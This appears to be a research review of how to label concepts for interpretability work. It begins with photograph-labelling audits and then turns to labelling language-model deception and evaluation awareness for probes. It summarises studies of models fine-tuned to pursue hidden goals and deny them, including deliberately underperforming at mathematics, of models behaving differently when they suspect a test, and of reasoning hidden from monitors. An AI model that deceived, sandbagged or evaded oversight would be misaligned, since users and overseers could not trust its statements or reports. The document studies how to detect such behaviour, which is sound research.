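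| Use | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot for all 32 concepts, 150 each | 4,800 | 23 dollars |
| Check of every mark for 8 rare concepts, about 1,000 each | 8,000 | 38 dollars |
| Random audit of 18 common concepts, 400 each | 7,200 | 35 dollars |
| 6 dropped concepts | 0 | 0 dollars |

For each concept in the pilot, one person labels 50 marked and 50 unmarked photographs chosen at random, and a second person labels half of them again. Neither should see the automatic label or the classifier's score, and both should check only a few concepts at a time.

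The team should drop a concept if the two people often disagree about it, or if even the marked photographs contain almost no examples. A small weight in the surrogate is a bad reason to drop a concept, because noisy labels shrink the weights of concepts that matter. Dropping a concept also doesn't remove its influence. If stoves drive the score and sinks have a correlation of 0.8 with them, a surrogate without stoves gives sinks 80% of the stoves' weight. Human labelling is therefore most useful for a concept that probably matters but has poor automatic labels.

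For rare concepts, people check every photograph the labeller marked. If they find no stoves in 50 unmarked photographs, up to about 6% of the unmarked group could still contain stoves, which could be more than the labeller found. Even so, the measured effect would be at least 94% of the true one if the misses are unrelated to the classifier's score. For common concepts, the team audits a random sample of marked and unmarked photographs, records the classifier's score for each, and applies the correction of Kluger and colleagues to one concept at a time. The pilot labels count towards these audits as long as the team records how it chose them.

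If the explanation is a surrogate that uses all the concepts at once, the correction needs photographs with human labels for every concept. After the pilot, 15,200 judgements are enough to label about 580 photographs for the 26 remaining concepts. The team can choose photographs with rare marks more often, provided it records each photograph's probability of being chosen. A bottleneck model needs the same kind of sample, and 580 photographs is more than the 340 that VH-CBM used. For a bottleneck model, the team should keep about 100 of the photographs out of training and use them to test the new labels.

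## Concepts that describe the model's own state

Developers of language models want labels such as "the model is being deceptive" or "the model believes it is being tested", so that they can train probes to recognise these states from a model's activations. Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a stove by looking at it, but nobody can check these labels from the text alone, because they depend on what the model believes and intends.

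*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two fine-tuned language models that both deny pursuing a certain hidden goal. Fine-tuning gave only one of them that goal, so only its denial is a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure. Someone who reads only the denials has to give both the same label and will be right about one of them. Across many such pairs, accuracy is 50% whether one person or ten people label each transcript, although ten cost ten times as much.

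A few human labels cannot correct the automatic ones here either. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the average difference between the automatic label $f$ and the human label $Y$. If people can supply only a proxy $P$, the corrected estimate tends towards

$$E[f] - E[f - P] = E[P]$$

which is the frequency of the proxy. If $P$ means "someone told the model to lie", the result is the share of cases in which someone told it to lie.

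### Strategic deception and simpler explanations

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Much misleading behaviour has a simpler explanation than an intent to deceive. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need the toilet, because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog. Researchers can find out only by varying the situation and seeing whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. For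 example, a dog that keeps whining at a clearly sceptical owner has probably just learned a habit.

Smith and colleagues point out that we can often infer an agent's beliefs, goals or actions if we know the other two. An animal's goals are usually easy to guess, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. But a language model's goals are uncertain as well as its beliefs, and its only actions in an ordinary conversation are more statements.

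### Instructed lies and role-play

An easy substitute is to tell a model to lie and label its answer accordingly. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used such labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data for one probe placed the same true scientific statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. A linear classifier then learned to distinguish the two cases using the activations on the statement. The "dishonest" examples therefore contained no false statements, and the label reflected only the instruction.

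Another probe was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. A third used the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" In one test setting, the model plays a trading bot at a simulated company and receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

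Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt these probes for Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on new data. The model answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones. A score below 0.5, the level of chance, means a probe gets the order wrong more often than right.

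| Source of the probe's labels | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When each answer followed its own prompt, a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt, because only false answers followed it. Placing both answers after that prompt removed this clue, and the probe trained on instructions fell below chance. In the bracket test, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The probe trained on instructions usually rated the wrong answer as more honest, so its labels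 may have trained it to detect obedience more than honesty.

The new probe's training data included questions where the instructions called for a wrong answer, so that true answers could be told apart from obedient ones. Its perfect score on the bracket test is therefore unsurprising, and its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence. But on the model Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known shortcuts and still scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so there are probably other shortcuts that these tests don't detect.

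It is also unclear whether a false statement made in role-play is deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant, because users see the same false content either way. Smith and colleagues compare a role-playing model to an actor whose audience knows the play is fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, a secret agent has to tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but also narrated the agent's posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer, though the question may have prompted that suspicion.

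A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was another model, Qwen, and had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK role. If the prompt convinced the model, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, but a labeller who knows the facts would mark it as a lie.

### False statements as a substitute

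Researchers can avoid the question of intent by labelling statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues see advantages in this because such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But the label still depends on belief, so role-play and persuasive prompts still cause the same problems. The label also excludes true statements that mislead.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something: the text contains clear evidence for it, the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Their training set, FIBS, relies mainly on the first ground. It contains 163,016 transcripts, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" A reader can check the reply against the earlier text, so these labels are closer to a label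 such as "has a stove".

The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They compared the labels with the judgement of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate leaves out wrong labels that Claude Fable 5 agreed with.

The researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods that the text does not reveal. In one test, they took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, added a hint towards another answer, and labelled the model's answer deceptive if it followed the hint. But the hint came from an answer key, so following it might be a reasonable change of mind. Their follow-up question, whether the model would have given the same answer without help, partly avoids this problem because the correct reply is "no" even if the hint convinced the model. A probe may still be detecting the hint's influence instead of a lie.

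In another test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The researchers used only answers that Haiku scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100, which makes the task easier. The labels also reflect Haiku's assessment of the facts, which may differ from what the examined model believes.

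### When the probe and the label disagree

Researchers who fine-tune a model to have a hidden goal know what they trained it to do, but Smith and colleagues doubt that this is enough to establish the model's state. Fine-tuning may change what a model does without changing what it believes, and attempts to implant a belief sometimes fail, especially if the belief is implausible. If training also teaches the model to deny the belief, researchers can't find out whether the training worked by asking it.

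Hollinsworth and colleagues' results illustrate this difficulty. They tested eight such models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them and just over 0.80 for two. For the eighth, trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, it was only 0.63. They concluded that this model may not believe it has the goal. In support, they found that the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but it shows that a low score can mean either a poor probe or a wrong label, and telling these apart requires further evidence about the model's beliefs.

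One of the eight models recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denies doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these denials to business customers, at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, for whom the model behaves normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" that it has no hidden goal. They are judging a statement against the beliefs of the active character, whereas von Klinski and colleagues judge it against those of the default assistant, so the same statement could count as a lie under only one of the two standards.

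Asking a model whether it lied can work about as well as using a probe. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for a method that compares how likely the model is to admit or deny lying, and 0.908 for the researchers' most complex probe. Asking might be useless with a model that hid its lies more carefully.

The test also used only lies that a monitor had flagged in the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider such reasoning a good source of labels for current models, but deception that the reasoning doesn't mention gets labelled as honest. This limitation may become more serious if models get better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at this.

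A model that sincerely endorses a harmful aim can be dangerous without lying, so a probe for deception may have nothing to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes detected a deliberately deceptive model 96% to 100% of the time, but a second model, the "fanatic", evaded them. One of these probes defined deception with only two pairs of questions and answers.

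Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that use tools, because their actions can contradict what they say. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the steps that served the hidden task, and people can check those labels against the agent's actions. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the actions. The labels are useful for detecting actions the user did not request, but they are weak evidence about deception that a model starts on its own, because these agents were following instructions. Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple lies may also detect strategic deception, but nobody can test this without clear examples of strategic deception.

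### Labels for evaluation awareness

Researchers studying whether a model believes it is being tested usually label prompts by how they look. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts, and each pair presents one task in two ways, as a test and as ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) builds probes by subtracting the average activations for ordinary prompts from those for test prompts. It then compares the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, which helps to rule out some shortcuts.

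The label still records how the prompt was framed, which the model may not have noticed. Suppose a model recognises 70% of test prompts as tests and mistakes 10% of ordinary prompts for tests. Measured against the framing labels, a perfect yes-or-no detector of the model's belief would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and so an AUROC of only 0.80. A probe that recognised the format of test prompts could score 1 without detecting the belief. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best score across 35 open models was 0.86. We cannot tell from that score alone how much of the signal comes from belief and how much from format.

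Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives labels that people can check, but misses cases where the model suspects a test and doesn't say so. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words. Counts of explicit statements can also vary by measure. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that one measure found more such statements in Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, while data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite.

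### Features in system cards

Developers can also look for features that nobody labelled in advance. Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder features among the tools it tried for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 in that model's system card. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring unexpressed evaluation awareness and on inhibiting its internal representations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, gives "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" as example feature names.

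The names of such features still need checking. A feature named for guilt might respond to any text about guilt, including a novel. People can test this with passages about other people's guilt, which they can label by reading, but they cannot label the passages that matter most, where the model itself feels guilty or knows that it is doing wrong. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its actions are transgressive. A feature that represents an action as transgressive supports this, but the same feature might also respond to a fictional character's crime.

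### What changing a feature can show

A proxy label can arguably be useful without being exactly right. If a feature represents the model's belief that it is being tested, suppressing the feature should make the model behave as it would outside a test. Developers can check this prediction without a label for the belief. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes an early case in which Anthropic's researchers found that evaluation-related features became more active during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, then changed the model's activations along those features.

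The results for Opus 4.6 partly match the prediction. Anthropic reports in the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that inhibiting these representations modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. The tests may therefore understate how often the model would help with misuse once deployed. But Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also do this after deployment, and the tests would not understate the risk.

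Both explanations predict that the model will cooperate more when the feature is suppressed, so the experiment cannot show which is right. Measuring the feature on real attempts at misuse would help. If it is as active there as in tests, the second explanation becomes more likely. Mowshowitz also thinks the hypothesis should be fairly easy to test. He adds that the intervention reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on unstated awareness, so the feature may be related more closely to talking about tests than to recognising them.

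*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that behaviour changed only under strong interventions spread over several layers, which could also disrupt other things the model does, including recognising harm. Researchers can check for this by changing the activations by the same amount in random directions. If the random changes have less effect, the feature influences the behaviour, but its name could still be wrong.

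An intervention also cannot show how often a feature is inactive when the state it is named after is present. For example, a feature named "suspects a test" could affect behaviour whenever it is active and still be inactive in half the cases where that state is present. Estimating that share would require a set of cases where the state is known to be present, and nobody has those labels.
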